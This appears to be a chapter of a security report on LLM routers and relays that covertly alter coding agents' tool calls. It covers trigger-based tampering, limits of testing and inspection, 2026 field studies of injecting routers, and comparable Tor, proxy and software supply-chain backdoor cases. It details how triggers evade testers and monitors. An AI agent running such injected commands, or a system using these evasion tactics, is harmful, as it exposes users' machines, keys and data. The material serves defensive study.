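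Testing combinations at random is wasteful if the tester can list them all. The previous section's five families with four settings each make 1,024 combinations. Running each one once is certain to include the one a trigger requires, if the list of settings is right. Random draws take 3,067 sessions to reach a 95% chance of including it, because many are repeats.

Even when a session meets the condition, the tester still has to recognise the altered command. If the tester does so only half the time, *c* is effectively halved, and the number of sessions needed rises from 29 back to 59.

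The tester doesn't know the trigger, so they can't know *c* or use the formula to certify a router. The formula is more useful for deciding where to spend effort. Going from 29 sessions to 290 achieves nothing if they all miss the trigger for the same reason, while a few sessions of a new kind might raise *c* from zero to a useful level.

Random checks also raise the operator's risk of being caught. In the example with a break-even risk of 0.5% a day, suppose that 10% of customers' sessions meet the trigger. If just one customer examines one randomly chosen session every two weeks, recognises any tampering, and publishes it, the daily risk is about 0.7%. This is above the break-even level, so tampering doesn't pay for a patient operator. Deterring such an operator therefore takes far less checking than proving the router clean. Checks don't deter intruders or operators with little honest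 income to lose, and they fail if the trigger recognises the customers who check.

### What no inspector can decide in general

Theory also limits how much of this guesswork a customer could avoid by reading the router's code, though people tend to overstate that limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is about what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can examine every possible program and always finish with the right verdict on whether it has that behaviour. Altering an answer under some condition is a behaviour of this kind.

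The difficulty comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* why obvious methods fail. Running a program for a million steps doesn't settle the question, because it might finish at step 1,000,001. (Similarly, an auditor who stops at the 50th request can miss a backdoor that triggers on the 51st.) Alan Turing proved that no method works for every program. If a perfect halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it finishes and finishing if the prediction is that it loops. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

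Evans uses the halting problem to show that perfect virus detection is impossible, and the argument also applies to routers. A router could relay every answer faithfully while running any program *P* in the background, with no access to the traffic. Once *P* finishes, the router starts altering answers. This router will tamper at some point if and only if *P* halts, so a method for deciding whether any given router will ever tamper would solve the halting problem. The trigger here is *P* finishing, and no inspector can always work out whether a trigger will ever be true.

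Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had reached the result for viruses more directly. He imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector is wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is cleared and does nothing, so isn't a virus, if it is called one.

Inspecting a particular router may still succeed, because the theorems concern a single method that must work on all programs, including ones written to defeat it. Cohen says that for any particular virus there is a detection scheme that catches it, although no scheme catches every virus. A short router that does nothing with the provider's answer except copy it from one connection to the other may be simple enough for an inspector to prove faithful.

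The theorems also allow a method that errs in only one direction, in which an inspector rejects every router whose code the inspector can't prove faithful. A correct inspector will let no backdoor through this way, but will also reject many faithful routers, especially large ones with many features. Evans describes the opposite compromise in virus scanners, whose makers let some viruses through because too many false alarms would annoy customers.

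Strictly speaking, the results don't apply to real computers, because the proofs assume unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle an inspector could simulate it until a state repeated. This helps little in practice, because even a small machine has too many states. Evans's example is a very cheap computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, and its number of possible states has more than 39,000 digits.

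The customer of a remote router can't read its code, and no finite list of test requests can prove it safe, because some router would pass all of them and tamper with the next. This limit matters more to the customer than undecidability. A trigger can also depend on a secret value, and if that value is long and random, no tester can realistically find the trigger by guessing. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes a related idea, constructing keys from data in a program's surroundings.

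Evans ends with a defence that doesn't require predicting what a program will do. Despite the impossibility result, a client can still confine a suspicious program, or watch it closely enough to stop a forbidden action as it happens, and he sees no theoretical reason why such a defence could not be perfect. It is hard, however, to define the forbidden actions without also blocking useful ones. Cohen ran into this problem with compilers, because one that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. For a router, the rule would have to block a swapped package while allowing routine format conversions. Such a rule is difficult to write, but a client can apply it to every response as it arrives, even if nobody ever finds the trigger.

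## Field measurements of routers and older proxies

The last section's examples used invented tampering rates. Two groups tested real routers in 2026, and their results look hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues caught nine of 428 routers changing commands, while Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. Older studies of web proxies and the Tor network tried to catch the same kind of selective tampering, and they show how much a test's results depend on the bait it uses.

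### Nine of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. They connected a sandboxed coding agent to each router and ran every command that came back. According to Crosley, a separate agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and classified them as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

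A router counted as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or software dependency that an attacker controlled. This narrow definition excludes routers that garble a command while converting it between formats and routers that supply a cheaper model.

| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
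| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with triggers are among the eight free routers that injected code.

The paid sample is too small for the difference between the columns to mean much. One router in 28 is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router used a planted key, but if paid routers did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no such router about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying makes the service more stable but doesn't prove that tool calls arrive intact.

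The researchers planted canary keys and counted one as used if it passed through a router and later produced activity on AWS. That router's operator may not have been the thief. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any router further along the chain could have leaked the key, and that automated scanners or compromised equipment could have produced the same signal. The same uncertainty applies to the wallet, which held less than $50. The nine injecting routers may also have been passing on commands that another router had altered. This makes little difference to a customer, but it matters when counting dishonest operators.

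The sample also came from the part of the market where malicious routers seem most likely. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. The study left out company gateways and invitation-only services, so a company can't use the overall rate of 2.1% to estimate how likely its own gateway is to be malicious.

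### The two routers with triggers

One of the free routers returned clean tool calls for the first 50 requests, then began injecting malicious ones. The other, described earlier, tampered only in auto-approved sessions on Rust or Go projects.

Liu and colleagues could not read either router's code, so they inferred these conditions from which requests led to tampering and which didn't. Other rules might fit the same observations. For instance, a router that waits until an account has spent a certain amount could look as if it were counting requests.

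Both discoveries depended on the design of the tests. If the researchers had sent each of the 428 routers only ten requests and used only Python projects, they would have found seven malicious routers and no triggers.

Two is a lower bound on the number of routers in the sample with triggers, because the tests could only detect triggers that a few sessions of ordinary coding would set off. A router whose trigger depended on a date several months away, or on the name of a particular company's project, would have been counted among the 419 apparently clean ones.

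Some of the other seven injecting routers may also have had triggers. The tasks included many shell commands and package installs, so a router that altered only install commands could easily have seemed to tamper unconditionally.

Nobody knows how many more than two hidden triggers the sample contained. Finding two suggests a total of about ten if the tests would set off one hidden trigger in five, or about 100 if they would set off one in 50. The right proportion is unknown and can't be estimated from the study, because the researchers saw only the triggers that fired.

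### Sessions where an attacker needed no trigger

Seven of the nine injecting routers showed no sign of concealment. A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why an attacker might not try to hide the injection.

The study's decoy routers, mentioned earlier, ran relay software with known weaknesses on 20 web domains and relays with weak passwords at 20 network addresses. They received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this was probably routine scanning, but other people later added the decoys to working chains of routers, and real customers' traffic began to arrive. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and some 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and answers. That traffic included 99 different credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or machines.

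All 440 sessions gave an intermediary a way to run shell commands, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. In the 401 auto-approved sessions, plain injection would have been enough to run them. A trigger would only have delayed detection, which may not matter to an attacker who wants one quick theft.

The customers had no way to know that their traffic was going through a decoy, and the first router in the chain may have passed any test they ran on it.

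In another experiment the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators share access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see more than seven Codex sessions. They often couldn't tell whether the key was being used by a router's operator, somebody further along a chain or an unrelated person. When a router runs on such a key, the stranger who owns the key can read the customers' work, even if the router's operator never alters an answer.

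### Twenty relays and no confirmed injection

Wu and colleagues tested a different part of the market in October 2026. They found candidate relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and English web searches. Most had to have an English interface and public prices, and accept credit cards or PayPal with a deposit of no more than $15. Half of the 20 relays charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more.

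To look for injected code, the researchers used the 50 requests for code and set-up instructions mentioned earlier, which covered package names, shell commands, web addresses, encoded content and installation steps. A program then searched the responses for packages with names close to expected ones, unfamiliar domains, dangerous commands and encoded text. It flagged 64 responses in the first round and 43 in the second. The researchers read them in context and judged them all harmless. Sixteen of the first 64 came from the official providers, so the program evidently gave false alarms easily. In some cases, it had treated a line-continuation mark as a package name.

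The upper limit of 0.09% given earlier for these 3,332 responses assumes that the responses are independent, which is doubtful because so many come from the same relays and repeat the same questions. The limit also covers only injections that the method would confirm. If the screening and review caught only half of the real injections, the limit for all injections would double. Wu and colleagues don't know what share they would catch, but they could have estimated it by planting some altered responses among the genuine ones.

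The number of responses also makes the sample look larger than it is. An estimate of the share of relays that inject code rests on at most 20 observations, one per relay. Finding no injection in 20 relays gives an upper limit of about 14% on that share, and a thousand more responses from the same relays would not lower it.

Some relays did return tool calls that they should not have. The four that returned forbidden calls in the first round returned 30 in total, all naming the dummy tool, and 24 came from one relay. A fifth relay returned two web search calls when the request had offered no tools. The official services returned no tool calls in either round. The relays' calls may have been translation errors, or an upstream model may have ignored the instruction, so they are poor evidence of an attack. They do show that an agent can receive a tool call that its user has explicitly ruled out,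 which is a good reason for the client to enforce the rule itself.

Five relays also reported far more input than the researchers had sent. For one question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, two relays reported 4,416. Either hidden instructions added to the request or false token counts would explain the difference. Adding instructions would let a relay influence an answer without editing it afterwards.

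### What changed between the two rounds

Wu and colleagues retested the 35 pairings of a relay and a model 11 to 18 days later. Nine were flagged in both rounds as differing from the official model, five only in the first round, two only in the second, and 19 in neither.

Three of the five flags that disappeared had been close to the threshold, so chance may explain their loss. Other changes were much larger. One relay's accuracy on GPT-6 Astra was 24 percentage points below the official figure in the first round and three points below in the second. Another relay's accuracy fell from slightly above the official figure to 25 points below it. In the second round, that relay sometimes returned the answer that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes returned the correct answer, which suggests that some of its traffic was reaching an older model.

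Such changes can have ordinary causes, such as a relay changing its suppliers or assigning different accounts to different models. The researchers also didn't retest the official services against themselves in the same way, so they can't say how many flags would change even if the relays did nothing.

Before relying on the accuracy test, Wu and colleagues measured what it could detect, using the simulated mixtures of official and substitute answers described earlier. They ran 1,000 simulations for each mixture, and the full results vary widely between pairs of models.

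| Advertised model | Substitute | Flagged at 10% replaced | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
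| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

With no answers replaced, the test raised no flags in 1,000 simulations for either advertised model. The detection figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose their questions partly by looking at the answers of the same three substitutes. Even so, a relay that passes probably isn't replacing a quarter of its Opus answers with Haiku, but it could well be replacing a quarter of its Astra answers with Luna. The search for injected code had no such calibration, so its clean result is harder to interpret.

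### Why both results can be right

The simplest explanation is that the sample was small. If every router on the market had a 2.1% chance of injecting code, and both studies were equally good at detecting it, a sample of 20 would contain no injecting router about 65% of the time. At the 3.6% rate that the earlier study found for paid routers, this would happen about 48% of the time.

The two studies also sampled different kinds of businesses. A free router passed around in a chat group earns nothing from its users, so its operator may want something else from them. All the relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged for access and took cards or PayPal, which presumably makes their operators easier to trace. Such operators have more to lose, according to the argument in the previous section. Neither study tested whether this accounts for the difference.

 

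The workload probably matters more than either. Liu and colleagues looked for altered tool calls in sessions where an agent was constantly making them. Wu and colleagues sent standalone requests with tool use switched off and read the code in the written answers. A router that rewrites only tool calls would have had nothing to rewrite in the second study, which could therefore have missed the two routers with triggers, and possibly all nine.

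The studies also checked the answers in different ways. Running a command in a sandbox can expose behaviour that isn't apparent from reading it, such as a package with an innocent name connecting to an attacker's server. But a payload that stays inactive after installation could go undetected in the sandbox, while a reader might notice the package's misspelt name.

Wu and colleagues say their result is compatible with attacks found in agent sessions, and they advise against pooling the two sets of rates. Running the agent tests on their 20 relays would help separate the effect of the sample from that of the workload.

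### Open web proxies and fake advertisements

An open HTTP proxy fetches web pages for anyone who connects to it. People use such proxies to hide their IP address or get around blocks, usually without knowing who runs them. If a page is unencrypted, the proxy can change it before passing it on.

*A Large-scale Analysis of Content Modification by Open HTTP Proxies* (Tsirantonakis, Ilia et al., 2018) covers 65,871 proxies collected over two months in 2017 from 15 free lists and one paid one. Only 19,473 of them ever fetched a test page. Of these, 7,441 (38%) changed the page in some way, and 1,004 (about 5%) did so in a way the researchers considered malicious. Many of the others that changed the page removed advertisements or trackers, which some users would welcome.

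The researchers suspected that some proxies would alter only pages they could make money from, so they built two decoy websites. One was a plain, static page. The other had scripts, material from another site, and three fake advertisements based on real advertising networks' sample code. A proxy that replaces other people's advertisements with its own would ignore the plain page but might change the other one. The researchers hosted both sites on Amazon's servers because a university address might have revealed that they were decoys. They also fetched the BBC's home page through each proxy to see whether any treated a real site differently.

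The researchers had written the decoy pages, so they knew what each proxy should return. One page changed between downloads, so they downloaded it several times without a proxy, marked the parts that varied, and compared the structure of each proxy's copy with the parts that didn't. People testing a router don't know exactly what should arrive, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next.

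Among the malicious proxies, 47% injected advertisements, 39% injected code that collected information about the user, and 12% tried to send the user to pages containing malware. This definition of malice is much broader than the one Liu and colleagues used, so the lower rate for routers (2%, compared with 5% for proxies) doesn't show that routers are safer.

As with the routers, paying did not guarantee safety. Among working proxies, 5.8% of those found only on free lists were malicious, compared with 6.2% of those found only on the paid list and 2.0% of those found on both.

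The long duration helped because malicious proxies were often unavailable. Half of them responded to fewer than 9% of the hourly connection checks, while half of the legitimate ones responded to more than 64%. A single-day survey would have missed many of the worst proxies.

Tsirantonakis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out proxies that altered only selected downloads to avoid detection. They also note that their comparison would miss a proxy that swapped one advertisement for another from the same network, because that part of the page was supposed to change.

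### Tor exits that attacked some of the time

The Tor network hides a user's address by passing traffic through three relays run by volunteers. The last relay, the exit, connects to the destination and can read or change whatever isn't encrypted all the way there. Winter, Köwer and colleagues, in *Spoiled Onions* (2014), repeatedly scanned all the exits, about 1,000 at a time, with two programs that tested for different kinds of misconduct.

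To detect tampering, their program exitmap connected through each exit to a destination whose correct response they already knew, such as a server's encryption certificate, and raised an alert if something else came back. It scanned the whole network several times a week for seven months. The researchers list 40 bad exits, two of which they had found by hand before exitmap existed. Thirty of the 40 were attacking users, and the other ten had faulty settings, ran antivirus software that intercepted connections, or were subject to censorship.

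Twenty of those 30 seem to have belonged to one person or group, because they all used forged certificates with the same root. Thirteen of the 20 attacked only a share of connections, from 12% to 86%. When the researchers repeated a scan to confirm an attack by this group, the exit sometimes did not attack again. This makes it harder to get such exits blocked, because Tor's administrators reproduce a reported attack before they block an exit.

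Repeated scanning works well against an exit that attacks connections at random. If it attacks 12% of them, 24 independent scans have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and a network scanned several times a week reaches that number within a couple of months. The researchers found the 12% exit four days after their first full scan. They could not have relied on repeated scans to find an exit that attacked only connections to a particular website.

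The other program, HoneyConnector, looked for stolen credentials. Over about four months, it logged in to the researchers' own file and mail servers through the exits, without encryption, using a different password each time. Of the roughly 54,000 sets of credentials it sent, strangers later tried 128, which the researchers traced to 27 exits. Because each set had passed through only one exit, the researchers could identify where it was stolen with more confidence than is possible in a chain of routers.

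Only two exits appeared in both programs' results. An exit that stole passwords usually did not alter the traffic, so a test for tampering would have missed it.

Thieves sometimes waited to use a password. About half of the login attempts came within 48 hours, but one came after 63 days. Passwords sent near the end of the study had less time to be used, so the count of 27 is probably too low. The count of 17 routers that used planted AWS keys may also be too low, since a thief could still have been holding an unused key when the researchers stopped watching.

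Winter and colleagues tried to make their traffic look ordinary. Their scanner used two relays instead of connecting to the exit directly, because a malicious exit could have recognised a direct connection and left the traffic alone. They copied how the Tor browser opens encrypted connections, filled mailboxes with dummy messages, and changed their file server's status messages to match those of a more common server. They also published their code. Attackers can study it, but the researchers hoped that many people would run it with their own servers as destinations, so that no single address would reveal the scans.

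### Exits that attacked only certain sites

Such scans can miss exits that interfere with only a few sites. In May 2020 Tor's administrators found a group of exits that interfered only with connections to a few cryptocurrency sites, according to the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory*. These sites would normally redirect a visitor who typed an address without "https" to the encrypted version. The exits blocked the redirect, so the visitor stayed on an unencrypted page that the attacker could read and change.

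*How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users*, by the pseudonymous researcher nusenu (2020), made the operation public that August. According to the text of the post on ccinfo.nl, the main targets were bitcoin mixers, services that pool and redistribute coins to obscure their origin. The exits replaced the bitcoin address on the page with the attacker's own, so the victim's payment went to the attacker. The post says the attacker treated websites differently to make detection harder. The Tor Project describes the targets as exchanges rather than mixers.

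This trigger was very narrow because it required a visit to one of a few sites, an address typed without "https", and a user who didn't notice the missing lock symbol. The attacker made up for that by running many exits. On 22 May 2020 the attacker may have controlled around 380, almost a quarter of the total, according to *Mixing Up The Tor Network* (2020). The attacks had begun in January, and the attacker went on to add thousands of servers to the network, according to The Record's *thousands of tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year*.

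A program like exitmap can check nearly every exit in less than a minute, but it will miss an attack if none of the pages it visits is on the attacker's list. Testers could have guessed that cryptocurrency sites would be on it, because changing one line of text there sends money straight to the attacker, but Rust and Go would have been harder to guess.

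## Case reports of software that stayed clean before it acted

Liu and colleagues had to infer the two routers' triggers from outside because they couldn't read the code. Investigators of attacks on ordinary software often have a copy of the program and can read the trigger condition in it. Seven such attacks between 2018 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare how the software came to be trusted, what condition triggered the attack, how long the software stayed clean, and what exposed it.

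Trusted software can become harmful in three ways. The installed code may already contain the trigger. A later update may add malicious code to a clean program. Finally, someone new may take control of the software, or the existing owner's intentions may change. Real attacks often combine these, so this section groups cases by the step that mattered most.

### A trigger already in the code

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of tools for managing computer networks. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US government used it, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Customers trusted Orion because it came from an established company that digitally signed each update. To exploit this trust, the attackers only had to get inside the company. They had done so by January 2019, as SolarWinds (2021) told the US Senate.

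They then tested their access in October 2019 by slipping harmless code into an Orion release, which reached customers unnoticed, according to Zetter's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*. On 20 February 2020 they placed a tool on the build servers, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. The tool added a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, just before the automated system compiled and signed the program. Customers began receiving the backdoored program in March.

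FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes several conditions that had to be met before SUNBURST acted. It did nothing until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old. It then checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network and looked for security and analysis tools. If those checks passed, it looked up an internet address under a domain that the attackers controlled, and the reply could make it continue or shut down permanently. A laboratory machine that ran the update for ten days would have shown nothing unusual, and even three weeks might not have been enough, because the machine also had to pass the other checks.

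The last condition let the attackers choose victims one at a time. Customers downloaded the affected versions up to 18,000 times, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. Some of the others never installed the update, or installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its controllers.

The SUNBURST backdoor was built to wait about two weeks on each machine before acting, but it went undetected for almost nine months after SolarWinds signed the first malicious update. The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, before the backdoor was discovered, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*.

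The discovery began in November 2020, when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, received an alert that an employee had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the company asked the employee, who had not registered one. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021), more than 100 employees investigated, and they took the whole Orion platform apart after exhausting nearly every other lead. They examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code, according to The Record. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

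SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer support cases that may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but they had not found the cause. Formal certification would probably not have helped either. The affected versions had not gone through Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but SolarWinds told the Senate that the level of testing it used would not have found the backdoor.

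Because certain replies made SUNBURST stop permanently, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy could also use the remote condition as a kill switch. The kill switch didn't remove attackers who had already moved further into a victim's network.

A group of packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had far longer delays. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages published there in 2023 and 2024. Developers had downloaded them about 9,500 times. The packages earned trust because nearly all of their code worked as described. The database packages were set to trigger on 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028, depending on the package. After that date, every database query would have had a 20% chance of crashing the program. A developer who installed one of them in 2024 could have used it for three or four years before the crashes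 began.

One of the nine packages, made for programs that control industrial equipment, could cause crashes immediately rather than only after a distant date. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also began making some commands to the equipment fail silently.

Socket found the packages by analysing their code, almost two years before the first trigger date. A tester could also have exposed the database packages by setting a computer's clock to 2029. Each query would then have had a 20% chance of causing a crash, so 14 queries would have given a 95% chance of at least one crash. Without the clock change, the same test could have run for a year without detecting the problem.

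### A new maintainer

Event-stream was a JavaScript package with well over a million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. In 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to take over, and Tarr gave them the right to publish new versions. People trusted the package only because of Tarr's years of work on it and the many other packages that depended on it.

In September the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. A malicious version of flatmap-stream followed on 5 October, almost four weeks later, and many projects picked it up automatically. Its payload was encrypted, and the decryption key was the project description of a bitcoin wallet called Copay. Inside Copay, the code tried to steal the keys to wallets with large balances. In any other project the decryption failed and nothing happened.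 Riordan and Schneier had described this way of using a program's surroundings as a key 20 years earlier.

The malicious code used an outdated decryption function, which caused newer versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to print a warning. A developer traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported the package on 20 November. The npm registry removed it six days later, 52 days after the malicious version came out.

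The attacker in the XZ Utils case put in much more work, making mostly useful contributions for more than two years before releasing a backdoor. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to its maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had little time for the project. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released version 5.6.0 with the backdoor.

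The backdoor affected only certain Linux systems. It acted only inside the program that handles remote logins over SSH, where it let in anyone who held a particular secret key. A tester without the key could have tried to log in a million times without setting off the payload. This is the *c* = 0 case from the theory section.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while measuring performance. He noticed that SSH logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered an odd error from an automated test some weeks before. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. Most of the Linux systems that had adopted the new version by then were test editions, so the attacker had very little time to use a backdoor that had taken more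 than two years to prepare.

Tarr built event-stream's clean record, whereas Jia Tan had also built a record of their own. It is not publicly known whether Jia Tan planned the attack from the first patch.

### A malicious update

An MCP server is a program that gives an AI agent access to a service such as email. The postmark-mcp package on npm copied an MCP server made by Postmark, an email company that had no connection with the package. The first 15 versions worked properly. The next, released on 17 September 2025, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address chosen by the package's developer. The code had no trigger, and the copying began with the first email a user's agent sent.

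The security company Koi Security reported this on 25 September, after its scanning software flagged the change in the package's behaviour. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding their users' email.

The developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, so its fifteen clean versions covered two days. Several accounts of the case emphasise the number of versions, but such a count can be as misleading as 10,000 clean answers from 1,000 new accounts.

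Browser extensions update themselves, so an attacker with an established extension can wait for years and still reach every user within days. In December 2025 Koi Security reported on an operation it calls ShadyPanda. Five of the operation's extensions had about 300,000 users in total when an update in mid-2024 turned them into backdoors. Some dated from 2018 or 2019, so they had been clean for about five years. One of the five, Clean Master, carried Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels.

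After the update, each browser checked a server once an hour for new code to run. The operator could change the payload at any time, so someone who examined the extensions while the payload was harmless might have found nothing wrong. The extensions also hid their malicious behavior while the browser's developer tools were open. They stayed active for more than a year before Koi's report.

Koi believes that the same group ran these extensions throughout. If so, the group either changed its plans in 2024 or had always meant to wait. The extensions would have stayed clean for the same five years in either case, so users could not have told from their behaviour which was true.

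### LiteLLM: hardly any wait, and a disputed cause

The closest case is LiteLLM, router software that organisations can host themselves. People had come to trust it because it was useful. It was normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, then version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

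Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. Neither waited for a date or a request count, and the period of clean service came entirely from earlier versions. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

Accounts of how the attacker managed this differ. Liu and colleagues describe it as dependency confusion, as Crosley notes, and Help Net Security repeats that explanation. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as an organisation's private one, and the installer fetches the wrong package. The reports from the companies involved describe a stolen publishing token instead, and they fit together well:

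- In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the automated systems behind Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws. Its maker replaced its credentials around 1 March but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).
- On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
- LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing which version to use, and kept its publishing credentials where the scanner could read them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run the company behind LiteLLM, name both as causes.
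- On 24 March the attacker uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release.

PyPI also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, and it is in a good position to know because it received the uploads and later worked with the maintainers. The stolen token is a better explanation than confusion between two packages, which the attacker didn't need because they published under LiteLLM's real name with its real credentials.

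The reports also differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's download figures support the longer time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, while all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 installs a minute. The 119,000 downloads average about 780 a minute over 152 minutes, a little under half the normal rate, but nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, far above the normal rate.

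The discovery was even more accidental than Freund's. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, opened the code editor Cursor, which started a small program that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded LiteLLM's newest version. A bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly, and the machine reached about 11,000 processes. By FutureSearch's timeline, the engineer had to force a restart at 11:09, 17 minutes after version 1.82.8 was uploaded. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this bug.

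The malware targeted credentials, and none of these reports describes it altering a model's answers. It affected people who installed LiteLLM with Python's package installer, or whose other software did so for them. People who ran the official router image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were not affected because that image pinned its components to specific versions.

Although the attack is known for its speed, it included a delayed trigger in Trivy, the tool that exposed LiteLLM's credentials, rather than in LiteLLM itself. The malicious Trivy scanned the user's software as normal, so its output gave no reason for suspicion. On developers' own machines, it also installed a small program that kept checking a web address for further instructions. Aqua Security reports that the address at first led only to a joke music video. By 22 March it was supplying a new payload.

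### Which check could have caught each one

Most of the checks that failed were sensible, but they were run on the wrong version, the wrong copy of the code, or a machine where the trigger condition was false.

| Case | A check that would have missed it | A check that could have caught or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| SUNBURST | Reading SolarWinds' source code, or verifying the signature | Comparing separate builds of the same source, or blocking unexpected connections from the server |
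| NuGet packages | Tests with the clock left alone | Reading the code, or setting the clock forward |
| event-stream | Tests in any project except Copay | Examining each new dependency and each new version of it |
| XZ Utils | Reading only the public repository | Comparing the release files with the repository |
| postmark-mcp | An audit of any of the first 15 versions | Comparing each update with the version before, or checking who receives outgoing email |
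| Browser extensions | A review at the time of submission | Reviewing every update, and forbidding code downloaded later |
| LiteLLM | An audit of version 1.82.6 | Fixed versions, or a delay of a few days before installing updates |

In several of these cases, comparing copies of the software could reveal the backdoor without anyone setting off the trigger. The SUNBURST attackers never changed SolarWinds' source code, so even a perfect review of it would have found nothing, but a second build on a clean machine would have differed from the compromised one. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way to go unnoticed. In XZ Utils, part of the backdoor was only in the release files, not in the public repository. Few people compared the two, and such files often differ for harmless reasons.

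After the attack, LiteLLM used a similar comparison to check its earlier versions. The company compared releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and found that they matched. This is good evidence that the older versions contained no dormant trigger.

One of the two defences PyPI recommends against bad updates is a lock file, which records the exact contents of every package a project uses so that an installer rejects anything different. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest. Specifying a version by its label may not be enough, because the attackers who compromised Trivy also moved nearly all the version labels of one of its components to malicious code. Projects that had specified an old version received the new code anyway. A lock file with checksums avoids this problem because a checksum depends on the package's contents.

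The other defence is a cooldown, a rule that makes an installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have protected everyone from the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It would not have helped much in the other cases, because the malicious versions were public for longer. Postmark-mcp's was public for eight days before Koi's report, flatmap-stream's for 52 days until its removal, XZ Utils' for about five weeks, and SUNBURST for almost nine months. A cooldown works only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. Malware that steals immediately may be noticed in that time, but if the payload also stays dormant, the cooldown expires before it acts.

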